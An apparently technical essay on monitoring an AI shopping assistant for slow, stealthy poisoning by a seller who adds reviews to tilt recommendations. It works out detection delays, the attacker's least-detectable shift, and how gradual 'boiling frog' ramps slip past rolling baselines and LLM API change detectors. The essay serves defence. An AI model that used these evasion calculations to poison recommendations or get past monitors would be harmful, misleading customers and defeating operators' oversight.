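For the two-point shift, D is 0.32 per day and γD is 320. The threshold is 5.79 and the delay is 4.79/0.32, or about 15 days. The three-sigma rule took 72 days to catch the same shift, even though it allowed more false alarms. With the same 1,000-day interval between false alarms, it would take about 91 days.

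For the 0.2-point shift, D is 0.0032 per day and γD is only 3.2. The threshold is 1.79, and the delay is 0.957/0.0032, or about 299 days. Multiplying the shift by its duration gives the damage in point-days. One point-day means A's share was one percentage point too high for one day.

| Shift in A's share | γD | Average delay | Point-days before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 2,000 | 3.3 days | 17 |
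| 2 points | 320 | 15 days | 30 |
| 0.2 points | 3.2 | 299 days | 60 |
| 0.02 points | 0.032 | 851 days | 17 |

At 400 queries a day, the 0.2-point attack steers about 240 customers to A before detection, compared with 120 for the two-point attack. Under these settings, the most damaging constant shift is about 0.26 points, which yields 61 point-days. Below that, the extra time before detection no longer makes up for the smaller effect. A shift of 0.02 points for more than two years has about the same total effect as a shift of five points for three days.

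The operator also could not put much confidence in an alarm about the 0.2-point shift, because the chance of a false alarm over the same 299 days is roughly one in four.

Lorden's formula gives poor estimates here, so the newer analysis is necessary. With γ at 400,000 answers, ln(γ)/D is about 16,100 answers for the two-point shift, or 40 days instead of 15. For the 0.2-point shift, it is about 4,000 days, which is impossible because the monitor raises an alarm every 1,000 days on average even when nothing is wrong.

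The newer approximation is rough for the two-point shift if the operator updates once a day. One day's evidence varies by about 0.8, which is large compared with the threshold of 5.79, so the total often overshoots. With a standard correction for overshoot, the same threshold would give a delay of about 18 days and about 2,600 days between false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 4.9 restores the 1,000 days between false alarms and brings the delay back to about 15 days. The approximation is better for the 0.2-point shift because the daily steps are ten times smaller.

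More data makes small shifts much easier to detect. With 40,000 queries a day, the 0.2-point shift provides as much evidence per day as the two-point shift did with 400, and the delay is again about 15 days. The seller can adapt to this too, but his best shift falls to about 0.026 points, and the damage falls from 61 point-days to 6. Each customer is therefore less likely to be steered. But each point-day now affects a hundred times as many customers, so the seller still steers about 2,400 people before the alarm, ten times as many as before.

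### What the attacker has to know and control

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows γ, which an operator has no reason to publish. Ramtin and colleagues argue that sophisticated attackers can often infer or estimate parts of a detection strategy. They also cite earlier work on CUSUM in which the attacker does not know γ.

In the shopping example, the seller can do almost as much damage with only a rough estimate of γ. The best shift depends on the square root of γ, so if his estimate is off by a factor of four in either direction, his shift is half or twice the best size and still does about 90% of the greatest possible damage. Keeping the threshold secret is sensible but doesn't solve the problem.

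The seller may find it harder to control the shift than to guess γ, because poisoning has unpredictable effects, as the uneven results in *Phantom Transfer* showed. He also cannot easily check his progress. He would need 562,500 answers, as many as anyone else, to confirm that A's share has risen by 0.2 points, and he has no access to the operator's logs.

Retrieval gives the seller finer control over the size of the shift. Suppose an assistant draws on the pool of 1,000 reviews, half in favour of each product, and recommends each product in proportion to its reviews. Four extra reviews for A raise its share of recommendations by 0.2 percentage points, and 42 raise it by two. The seller could therefore count the reviews he adds instead of measuring their effect. With a real language model, he would not know how much each review shifts the recommendations, but he could add only a few and hope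 the change goes undetected.

The shift can also grow gradually, as when a seller adds a few reviews a week. Suppose A's share rises by 0.02 points a day, from 50% to 52% over 100 days, and the operator runs a CUSUM tuned to a two-point shift. The CUSUM's total tends to rise only once the share exceeds about 51%, which is half the shift it is tuned to detect. That takes 50 days, and by then the attack has accumulated 25 point-days, almost as much as the sudden two-point attack did in total.

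*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) presents a detector for changing attacks on power-grid meters. The detector estimates the size of the attack, and which meters it affects, from the data as they arrive, rather than assuming a fixed attack. The paper also analyses attacks designed to escape CUSUM detectors and proposes further countermeasures, including a general test of whether the measurements still fit their normal distribution. The meter readings in its model follow known physical equations, but nobody has comparable equations for what a shopping assistant will recommend.

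### What the operator has to know

The 15-day and 299-day figures each assume a CUSUM tuned to the shift that actually occurs, which an operator would not know in advance. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, describes how a chart tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa. With γ still at 1,000 days, a CUSUM tuned to two points takes about 470 days to catch the 0.2-point shift, which gives the seller roughly 95 point-days instead of 60. One tuned to 0.2 points catches the two-point shift in about 29 days instead of 15.

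If the operator can run only one chart, the more sensitive one looks like the better choice here, since it detects the larger shift two weeks later but the smaller one almost six months sooner. The operator can also run several charts at once, or at each step use whichever size of shift best explains the data. Xie and colleagues describe methods of the second kind, which usually require going back over past data at every step. Practical versions therefore look only at a recent window, which would discard the evidence of a slow attack if it were too short.

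All these tests also need an accurate figure for A's share before the change, whether the operator sets it once or keeps updating it. If the assumed 50% is wrong by 0.2 points, the operator will either mistake normal behaviour for an attack or miss a real one.

The assumption that answers are independent is more doubtful. All the answers on a given day may draw on the same reviews and stock levels, and weekend shoppers may phrase their questions differently from weekday shoppers. Suppose A's true share varies by about one point from day to day as a result, independently each day. With 400 queries a day, this raises the daily standard error only from 2.5 points to 2.7. With 40,000 queries, the standard error rises from 0.25 points to about 1.03, and the delay in detecting the 0.2-point shift grows from 15 days to about 116, even if the operator allows for the daily variation. If the operator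 ignores it, the monitor will produce far more false alarms than planned. Adding queries on the same day can't fix this, because they all share that day's variation.

Lai showed in 1998 that, under certain technical conditions, a generalised CUSUM for dependent data remains close to optimal as γ grows. At each step, the operator calculates how likely the new observation is given all the earlier ones. As Xie and colleagues explain, the delay then has the same form as Lorden's, with D replaced by the average evidence per observation under the dependent-data model. But the operator must know how the answers depend on one another, both in normal operation and under attack. A shop might learn the normal pattern from its records, but it could only guess at the pattern under attack.

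### Whether a tiny shift matters

A 0.2-point shift at 400 queries a day sends less than one extra customer a day to A. An operator might reasonably decide to ignore it, because ordinary changes in stock or wording could easily move the share further, and investigating an alarm costs money.

The operator can build the monitor around that judgement. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual design problem by fixing the detection delay for a given change and then minimising false alarms. Suppose the operator wants to catch a 0.2-point shift within 30 days on average. With 400 queries a day, a false alarm will come about every 41 days, which makes the monitor nearly worthless. With 40,000 independent queries a day, false alarms would be more than 300 years apart. An operator with only 400 queries a day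 can't usefully monitor for shifts this small and should choose a larger target, such as two points.

The case for ignoring small shifts is weaker for a shop with many products. If 10,000 pairs of products each have their own monitor and 400 queries a day, a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days per monitor means ten false alarms a day. Reducing that to one every 1,000 days for the whole shop requires an interval of ten million days per monitor. The two-point shift then takes 44 days to catch instead of 15, which the operator can probably accept, but the 0.2-point shift takes about eight years.

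A seller with many products is easier to catch. If he pushes a hundred of them by 0.2 points each, the operator has 40,000 relevant answers a day. If those answers are independent, a single monitor that adds them up by seller could detect the pattern in about 15 days, long before any single-product monitor raised an alarm.

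## The baseline a monitor compares against

A well-tuned CUSUM can catch a two-point shift in about 15 days, but only if the operator knows what A's share was before the shift. The operator must calculate that share from earlier answers and decide which ones to use. A *frozen baseline* comes from one period, such as January, and stays the same until somebody replaces it. The monitor continually recomputes a *rolling baseline* from the most recent data, such as the last 30 days.

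A rolling baseline needs little upkeep because it adjusts on its own when stock, reviews and customers' tastes change. However, it also adjusts to an attack. If the seller moves A's share to 52% and keeps it there, a 30-day baseline will reach 52% a month later, and the monitor will treat that share as normal. The operator has only that month to notice the shift, and the gap between A's share and the baseline shrinks as the baseline moves. A month is far too short to detect a 0.2-point shift, which takes about 299 days even with a perfectly known baseline.

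### A ramp of 0.05 points a day

The seller can also avoid any sudden jump. Suppose A's share starts at 50% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. The assistant answers 400 questions a day, or 2,800 a week. The share measured in one week then has a standard error of about 0.94 points, and the difference between two weeks has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.34 points.

Adjacent weeks differ by 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 points, which is 0.26 standard errors. If the operator compares each week with the one before and raises an alarm at three standard errors, an alarm occurs in about one week in 325 during the ramp, compared with one in 741 by chance alone. Over the first 15 weeks of the attack, the chance of any alarm is roughly 4%.

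Weeks 1 and 15 differ by 14 × 0.35 = 4.9 points, or 3.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a rise that large in only about one comparison in 8,000. The answers are the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline makes all the difference. Here is how week 15 compares with several possible baselines:

| Baseline for week 15 | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The previous week | 0.35 points | 0.26 |
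| The previous 4 weeks | 0.88 points | 0.8 |
| The previous 12 weeks | 2.3 points | 2.3 |
| Week 1, frozen | 4.9 points | 3.7 |
| The 4 weeks before the attack, frozen | 5.1 points | 4.8 |

A longer rolling window helps. With the 12-week baseline, the operator has about a one in four chance of an alarm in week 15 and in each later week of the ramp, so the attack would probably not last much longer. But the gap to a rolling baseline stops growing once the whole window falls within the ramp, so a rolling baseline limits how fast the seller can move the share but not the total shift. If he halves his speed, the gap to the 12-week baseline never exceeds about 1.2 standard errors, however far A's share rises. The gap to the frozen baseline keeps growing as long as the share rises, so halving the speed only delays the 4.9-point gap from week 15 to week 29.

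### The "boiling frog" experiments

This kind of attack is named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues from Berkeley and Intel tried it on a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods part of a network with traffic (*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, 2008). They used traffic data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes. Each of its 54 links was measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

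The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. It described normal traffic across the network with four such patterns. For each new measurement, the detector calculated how much of the traffic those patterns left unexplained and raised an alarm if that amount was too large.

In these tests, the detector learned normal traffic from one week and looked for floods in the next. An attacker who controlled one node could add highly variable traffic during the learning week, so that the detector learned to treat large swings along one route as normal. A flood along that route the following week would then deviate little from the learned pattern.

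On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After one week of poisoning that added 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic gradually, by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed 50%. Giving the detector more than four patterns did not protect it. According to a companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, gradual attacks need much less added traffic than one-week attacks and take only moderately longer.

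In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) replaced ordinary PCA with a robust version designed to give unusual measurements less influence on the patterns it finds. Moderate poisoning made the original detector little better than guessing, while the robust detector's performance fell far less.

The same defence would not help much against the seller's ramp. Robust methods discount data that look out of line with the rest, and no week in a steady ramp does. The median, a standard robust alternative to the mean, is identical to the mean for twelve evenly rising weekly shares, so a baseline built on it would follow the ramp just as closely.

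The seller's task is also easier because the ramp is his whole attack. The network attacker poisoned the detector to prepare for the real attack, a flood that could still be caught, but the seller never has to launch one. His reviews are already changing the assistant's answers, which make up the monitor's baseline, so he doesn't need to tamper with the monitor separately.

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2009) found the same weakness in anomaly detection for systems that assign coordinates to computers on a network. Some detectors that keep learning are harder to mislead. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and judged them more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields. This may be because physical laws link the readings in a plant, so an attacker has fewer ways to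 shift the baseline while keeping the readings plausible.

### How much data it takes to move a baseline

The experiments show that gradual poisoning can work, but not how the attacker's effort depends on the length of the window. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out this relationship for a very simple detector. The detector treats each observation as a point, takes the average of past points as the centre of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when a new point is further than a radius r from the centre. Points inside the radius enter the average, so the centre moves over time.

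To get the worst case, they assumed that the attacker knows the detector perfectly and supplies all the new data. Let n be the number of points the detector starts with, i the number the attacker adds, and D the distance the centre moves, measured in radii. (This D has nothing to do with the KL divergence.) If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points.

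If it keeps only n points at a time, then

D = i/n, so the attacker needs nD points.

The difference comes from how far each new point can move the centre. An accepted point can lie at most one radius, r, from the centre, so adding it to an average of n points moves the centre by at most r/n. With a fixed window, this limit is the same for every new point, so the maximum total shift grows linearly. With unlimited memory, the average includes more points over time, so each new one counts for less. After i new points, the total shift is at most 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) radii, which grows only logarithmically with i.

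Kloft and Laskov proved the straight-line result for a detector that removes an average point each time it adds a new one. They argue that it also holds when the detector removes its oldest point instead, as a rolling baseline does.

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by ten radii takes 10,000 points if the window is fixed and about 22 million if the memory is unlimited. Moving it by a fifth of a radius takes 200 and 221 points respectively. Unlimited memory therefore protects well against large movements but hardly at all against small ones, which are what a slow attacker wants. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web traffic, 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal region. When the detector was trained on 250 requests, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of them.

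Kloft and Laskov point out that unlimited memory also has a drawback, because a detector that never discards old data can't adapt. Suppose A's share of the shop's answers has averaged 50% for a year, and a product improvement then raises it permanently to 53%. An average over all past answers would take another year to reach 51.5%.

Their most encouraging result concerns an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν (nu) of the new data, with the rest coming from honest sources. The honest points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two forces balance when the average shift is

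ν / (1 − ν) radii.

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts, while one who supplies half can move it by one radius. By the same formula, the attacker would need to supply between about 5.5% and 15% of all traffic for the 20 web attacks. In a simulation of one of them, with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

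This limit would help a review site whose filter learns from the reviews it accepts, as long as honest customers keep writing most of them. It doesn't help an operator who monitors the assistant's answers, because once the seller's reviews have influenced the assistant, every customer's answer comes from the shifted distribution. No unaffected answers remain to pull the baseline back.

### Separating hostile drift from genuine drift

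A monitor that could distinguish attacks from ordinary changes could learn from the ordinary changes and ignore the attacks. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) tried to build one for classifiers that keep learning from incoming data, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They argue that existing drift detectors measure only how much the new data differ from the old, so an attacker can trigger a needless update or interfere with a necessary one.

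An attacker may scatter individual corrupted examples through the data stream, which can slow or distort the system's adjustment to a real change. The attacker may instead insert a coherent group of false examples that looks like a new pattern, which can cause the system to adapt to a change that never happened.

Their detector is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct recent data. It signals a change when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. Two additions make it harder to poison. One reduces the influence of examples that look extreme, and the other models noise and switches off inputs that seem corrupted.

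The researchers tested it on 12 data streams. In one experiment, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples, and in another they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. With the new detector, the classifier's accuracy never dropped sharply in the first experiment, even at 25%. With five existing detectors, accuracy often approached random guessing as the poisoning increased, and it fell below random guessing with the false patterns. The new detector also ranked first for robustness on every stream, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret because the paper scores robustness inconsistently. It defines the score as a loss, so lower should be better, but treats the highest scores as the best.

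The bigger problem for the seller's case is that the method could treat the seller's ramp as genuine drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that genuine drift becomes more common over time, while hostile examples stay a small share of the data and may come in bursts. The seller's ramp fits their description of genuine drift because it grows steadily and affects all the answers about A and B. The experiments also did not include anything like a slow ramp, since the wrong labels were random and the false patterns were inserted whole.

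A more recent study shows that an attacker who can fool a system may still have trouble evading the drift detector that protects it. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, combined a malware classifier with a detector that ranks files by how much they differ from its training data. A human analyst examined the 500 that differed most, out of a month's collection of 6,212 in one of the two datasets. To succeed, a malicious file had to fool the classifier and stay out of the analyst's 500.

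The researchers added harmless files containing a hidden trigger to the training data, so that malware with the same trigger would later pass as harmless. When the classifier was used alone on that dataset, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time with 100 such files and 91% to 100% with 1,000, depending on which model the attacker had used to design the trigger.

When the drift detector was also in place, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some of the detectors compress each file into a few numbers and then reconstruct it from them. As poisoned files accumulated, the network could no longer fit them all near the centre of the harmless class and still tell them apart, so it moved files with the trigger further away, where they looked more unusual. In one set-up with a small network, the average distance of these files from the centre doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33,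 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In a larger network, the distance stayed about the same or fell.

These were triggered attacks in a single round of retraining, so they provide little evidence about ramps, but the retraining method matters for any baseline. The defender retrained on the files that the drift detector had flagged as most unusual, after a person had roughly checked their labels. The attacker's files entered the training data because they were flagged and then passed this quick check. An operator who responds to each drift alarm by briefly looking at the new answers and adding them to the baseline gives the seller a similar opportunity.

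### The trouble with frozen baselines

A rolling baseline absorbs the attack, and freezing the baseline prevents this. The ramp calculation supports freezing it, but assumes that A's share would otherwise have stayed at 50%. Over a year, the share would probably change even without an attack. The manufacturer of B might fix a faulty battery, a magazine might publish a comparison, or the developer might replace the model behind the assistant.

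A legitimate two-point change triggers an alarm after about 15 days, just as an attack would. If nobody updates the baseline, the CUSUM restarts from zero after each alarm and raises another about 15 days later, or some 24 a year. With 10,000 pairs of products, even one such change per pair per year produces 27 new alarms a day, in addition to the false ones. Somebody has to investigate each of these and decide whether the new share is acceptable.

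That decision also gives the seller a way to succeed. Suppose an employee investigates an alarm at 53%, finds many recent reviews praising A, concludes that customers like it, and resets the baseline to 53%. The seller's gains so far are now part of the baseline. If the same thing happens at every alarm, the manual resets turn the frozen baseline into a rolling one, which climbs with the ramp in steps of about three points. After a year, A's share is at 68%, and the company has approved the rise half a dozen times without ever examining the total increase.

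### Rules for resetting

The easiest improvement is to keep several baselines of different ages. The operator can compare this week with last week, four weeks ago, thirteen weeks ago and the original frozen baseline. The recent baselines help to date a sudden change, and the older ones catch slow changes. More comparisons bring more false alarms, but a slightly higher alarm line corrects for this. With four comparisons, raising the line from 3 to about 3.4 standard errors keeps the total at one false alarm in 741 weeks, and the 15-week ramp still crosses it.

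Comparing against several baselines also shows whether a change was sudden or gradual. If a new model raised A's share in a single week, every baseline from before that week will show about the same gap. If the share is rising gradually, the gap grows with the age of the baseline, from 0.35 points after one week to 1.4 after four and 4.6 after thirteen. This narrows down the possible causes, but a product that is slowly becoming popular produces the same pattern as a slow attack.

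One rule is to reset a baseline only after a documented update, such as a new model or a revised system prompt, and only by the amount that the update explains. Suppose the model named A in 50% of its answers when the baseline was frozen. Just before releasing a new model, the operator gives both versions the same test questions. The old one names A in 52% of its answers and the new one in 55%. The release accounts for three points, so the new baseline should be 53%. Resetting it to 55% would hide the other two points, which were there before the release and still need an explanation.

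With 10,000 test answers from each version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so this works for changes of a few points but not for tiny ones. The rule has two other weaknesses. First, the release may contain the attack, if the seller's pages were part of the new model's training data. The operator would then accept a three-point shift caused by the attack as a documented change. Second, many legitimate changes have no release date. New reviews arrive every day, and the gap they create will grow until somebody has to judge it. The operator should therefore keep the original baseline after every reset, so that whoever judges the gap can see the total change as well as the latest step.

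A reset can also restore an earlier baseline. In one version of Kloft and Laskov's detector, if false alarms on normal traffic exceed a set rate, the system returns to a saved safe state and stops learning for a while. They also suggest waiting, for example 24 hours, before the detector learns from new data, so that the false-alarm rate can be estimated reliably. A one-day delay makes almost no difference to a slow ramp, because A's share rises by only 0.05 points a day. A three-month delay would add about 4.5 points to the gap, but the baseline would always be three months behind on legitimate changes.

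All of these rules still use answers that the seller may have influenced. The alternative is a *trusted reference set*, a collection of test material that the attacker cannot change. The operator might store the January reviews of A and B where neither sellers nor most employees can edit them, then have the current assistant answer a fixed set of questions using only those reviews. If the assistant names A in 50% of these answers and in 55% of its live ones, something outside the stored reviews has raised the live share.

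A reference set goes out of date like any other frozen baseline, and whoever refreshes it must avoid sources the seller can add to or edit. Independent laboratory tests are a better guide than another batch of reviews to whether A has improved. The set also can't show shifts in answers about products it leaves out, and if its questions leak, an attacker may be able to leave those answers alone and shift others.

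Cost limits its coverage too. Matching the live sample of 2,800 answers a week for every pair of products would double the number of answers the assistant has to generate. Most shops would therefore have to choose a few hundred pairs where a biased recommendation would do the most harm and rely on baselines of different ages for the rest.

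## Measuring drift in a language model's outputs

Every comparison with a baseline so far has assumed that the operator knows to watch A's share and can measure it correctly. A language model can change in many other ways, so it helps to distinguish between testing whether the output distribution has changed at all and testing whether it has moved in a direction that matters, such as towards A. Tests for any change can detect small shifts from few answers, but a switch to different hardware can set them off just as an attack can. Tests for a particular direction ignore most harmless changes, but they need many more answers, and someone has to choose the direction in advance.

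Many operators use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to a provider's model and receive the answers. The provider may change the model without telling them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025, during which the API looked the same. They included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.

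### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test for any change in a model behind an API. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. The test has five steps:

1. Send the model the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
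2. Repeat the request, for example ten times, and average each token's log probability. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Do the same again later.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the earlier average and the later one. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Pool all 20 replies, shuffle them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate S again. Do this many times. The proportion of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

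Suppose the replies contain only two tokens, whose average log probabilities move from −0.51 to −0.48 and from −1.32 to −1.40. The differences are 0.03 and 0.08, so S, their mean, is 0.055. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.055, the p-value is 0.003, and the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The averaging and shuffling are necessary because identical requests return slightly different log probabilities. The provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, often on a different machine, and both affect the rounding.

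A log probability is much more informative than an answer because it gives the token's probability directly, while an answer shows only which token the model picked. From answers alone, the operator needs 562,500 requests to tell 50.2% from 50%. If A's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, its log probability rises from −0.693 to −0.689. If the log probability typically varies by 0.02 between identical requests, 225 requests are enough to put that difference at three standard errors. However, this works only for one exact prompt, and only if the first token of the answer determines which product the assistant recommends.

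The choice of prompt hardly matters for detecting whether a model has changed in some way. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so it also affects replies to prompts unrelated to the training material. The longest prompt tested, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than the shortest.

### How well it works

To compare tests, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies have had between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning on one conversation each. Others have lost some of their weights or had random noise added to them. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

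Each test was rated by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would have an AUC of 1. The costs assume one round of sampling an hour for a year, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
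| Model equality testing, which compares the text of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three tests did worse with LoRA fine-tuning, probably because a LoRA step changes a model far less than a step of full fine-tuning does. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one full fine-tuning step.

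The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints (particular models served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. Nobody confirmed the changes. The researchers had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

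### Why the field rule can miss a ramp

In the field study, the researchers calculated S each hour by comparing the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. Instead of using the p-value, they reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 samples.

Suppose a provider replaces a model overnight, and its log probabilities move by 3 on average. Within a day, one window contains only old replies and the other only new ones, so S reaches about 3. If the same change happens steadily over 90 days, the log probabilities move by 0.033 a day. The centres of the two windows are always one day apart, so apart from noise, S stays at about 0.033 throughout, a thirtieth of the minimum. The rule misses any ramp slower than 1.0 a day, however large the total change.

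Lowering the minimum would not fix this. S is constant during a steady ramp, so after about four days its running average has risen to match it, and S no longer stands out. The rule has the same weakness as the rolling baseline. If the operator instead compared each day's replies with a sample stored before the ramp began, S would grow until it reached 3.

The minimum also excludes small sudden changes. If A's probability jumps from 50% to 55%, its log probability rises by 0.095 and B's falls by 0.105, so S is only 0.1. The researchers had reason to be strict because they had no list of real changes to check their results against and some endpoints were very noisy. They mention CUSUM as an alternative others could explore.

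In the shopping assistant, the one-letter prompt "x" tests the model and the machines it runs on, but it tests the system prompt only if the operator sends it through the assistant. The assistant doesn't retrieve reviews or read a customer's memory to answer "x", so the seller's 111 extra reviews could raise A's share to 55% without affecting the reply. To detect that change, the operator would have to send complete shopping questions, including the documents that the assistant retrieves for them.

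### Tests that need only text

Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. An outsider monitoring the other endpoints has only the text of the answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from a reference model and an API, or from the same API on two dates. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. In the second case, if nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one. The test statistic is the average similarity among old answers, plus the average among new answers, minus twice the average between old and new. If two old answers agree in 6 positions on average, two new ones also agree in 6, and an old and a new one agree in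 5, the statistic is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. Shuffling the answers between the groups shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Its median power, the share of changes it caught, was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The changes included *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and hidden watermarks in the text. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

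*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had less success with the method on quantized versions of smaller models. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The degree of quantization may explain part of the gap, since Gao and colleagues also found the test much weaker against the mildest quantization they tried. Its low score on TinyChange fits this explanation, because most of the changes there are even smaller.

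Counting matching positions also misses changes in how words are combined. Suppose half of the January answers read "A is reliable" and half read "B is flimsy", while half of the current answers read "A is flimsy" and half read "B is reliable". Each word is as common in each position as before, so the statistic is zero on average, even though the assistant has reversed its recommendation.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another text-based test. It draws one answer from the API and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The operator needs a trusted copy of the model, which rules out most commercial models.

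*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that comes close to the accuracy of log-probability tracking using text alone. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. It also relies on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of token is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. When two are tied, tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears, so the model sometimes gives one reply and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect with a tied prompt, but almost impossible to detect with a prompt that has one clearly most likely reply.

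The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. They store 50 replies to each of five tied prompts, then send each prompt three more times whenever they test for a change. With a two-way tie, all three replies are the same one time in four even if nothing has changed, but this happens for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. On an extended TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, which they also ran at temperature zero, cost $67 and reached 0.88.

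Over 23 days, researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The researchers compared each day's replies with a fixed sample from the start, so a slow change could not become part of the baseline. But the method relies on ties between possible outputs, and these break so easily that it can't show how far a model has moved or in which direction. Even after a harmless update, the operator has to look for new ties.

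The shop's question about two equally good products is close to a tie, which the operator can exploit by testing at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 0.1, a 55–45 split becomes 88–12, and a 50.2–49.8 split becomes 52–48. The operator could therefore detect the 0.2-point shift with about 5,600 test answers instead of 562,500, again provided that a single token settles the recommendation. The same effect helps the seller if the assistant serves its customers at a low temperature. A push that would raise A's share of recommendations from 50% to 55% at temperature 1 would raise it to 88% at T = 0.1.

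### Asking the same question many times

To find out whether a change favours A, the operator has to convert each answer into a form a statistical test can use. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes giving each interaction a score and running a change detector on the sequence. The shop could score an answer 1 if it recommends A and 0 if it recommends B. Other operators might score refusals, or how often users correct the assistant. No single score suits every system, and the detector will miss any change that doesn't affect the chosen score.

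Xie also points out that a deployed model's answers depend on one another through conversation history, user feedback and shared documents. Monitoring them calls for a detector built for dependent data, such as the generalised CUSUM that Lai analysed. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run weekly on fresh data, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The scores can come from live answers or from a fixed set of questions asked repeatedly. Outside auditors can usually use only the fixed set. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for using repeated queries to audit which brands chatbots recommend. The paper warrants some caution because its first version included results from artificial data and from a field that counted the word "Research" instead of brands. The second version corrects or withdraws these results. Żatuchin is also affiliated with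 Rankfor.AI, a company whose commercial product uses the protocol.

The corrected version no longer recommends a fixed number of repetitions. It advises running a small pilot to measure two variances: v, the variance between the things to be compared, and e, the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The reliability of an average over n runs is

v / (v + e/n),

which reaches 0.8 when n = 4e/v. For 250 different questions put to three models, v was 0.414 and e was 0.080, so a single run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, put to Google's Gemini, v was only 0.006 and e was 0.082. The formula then gives about 55 runs, but v was so uncertain that the data could not settle the number. In a preregistered check on three datasets from other research groups, the pilot's predictions held in 37 of 39 cases.

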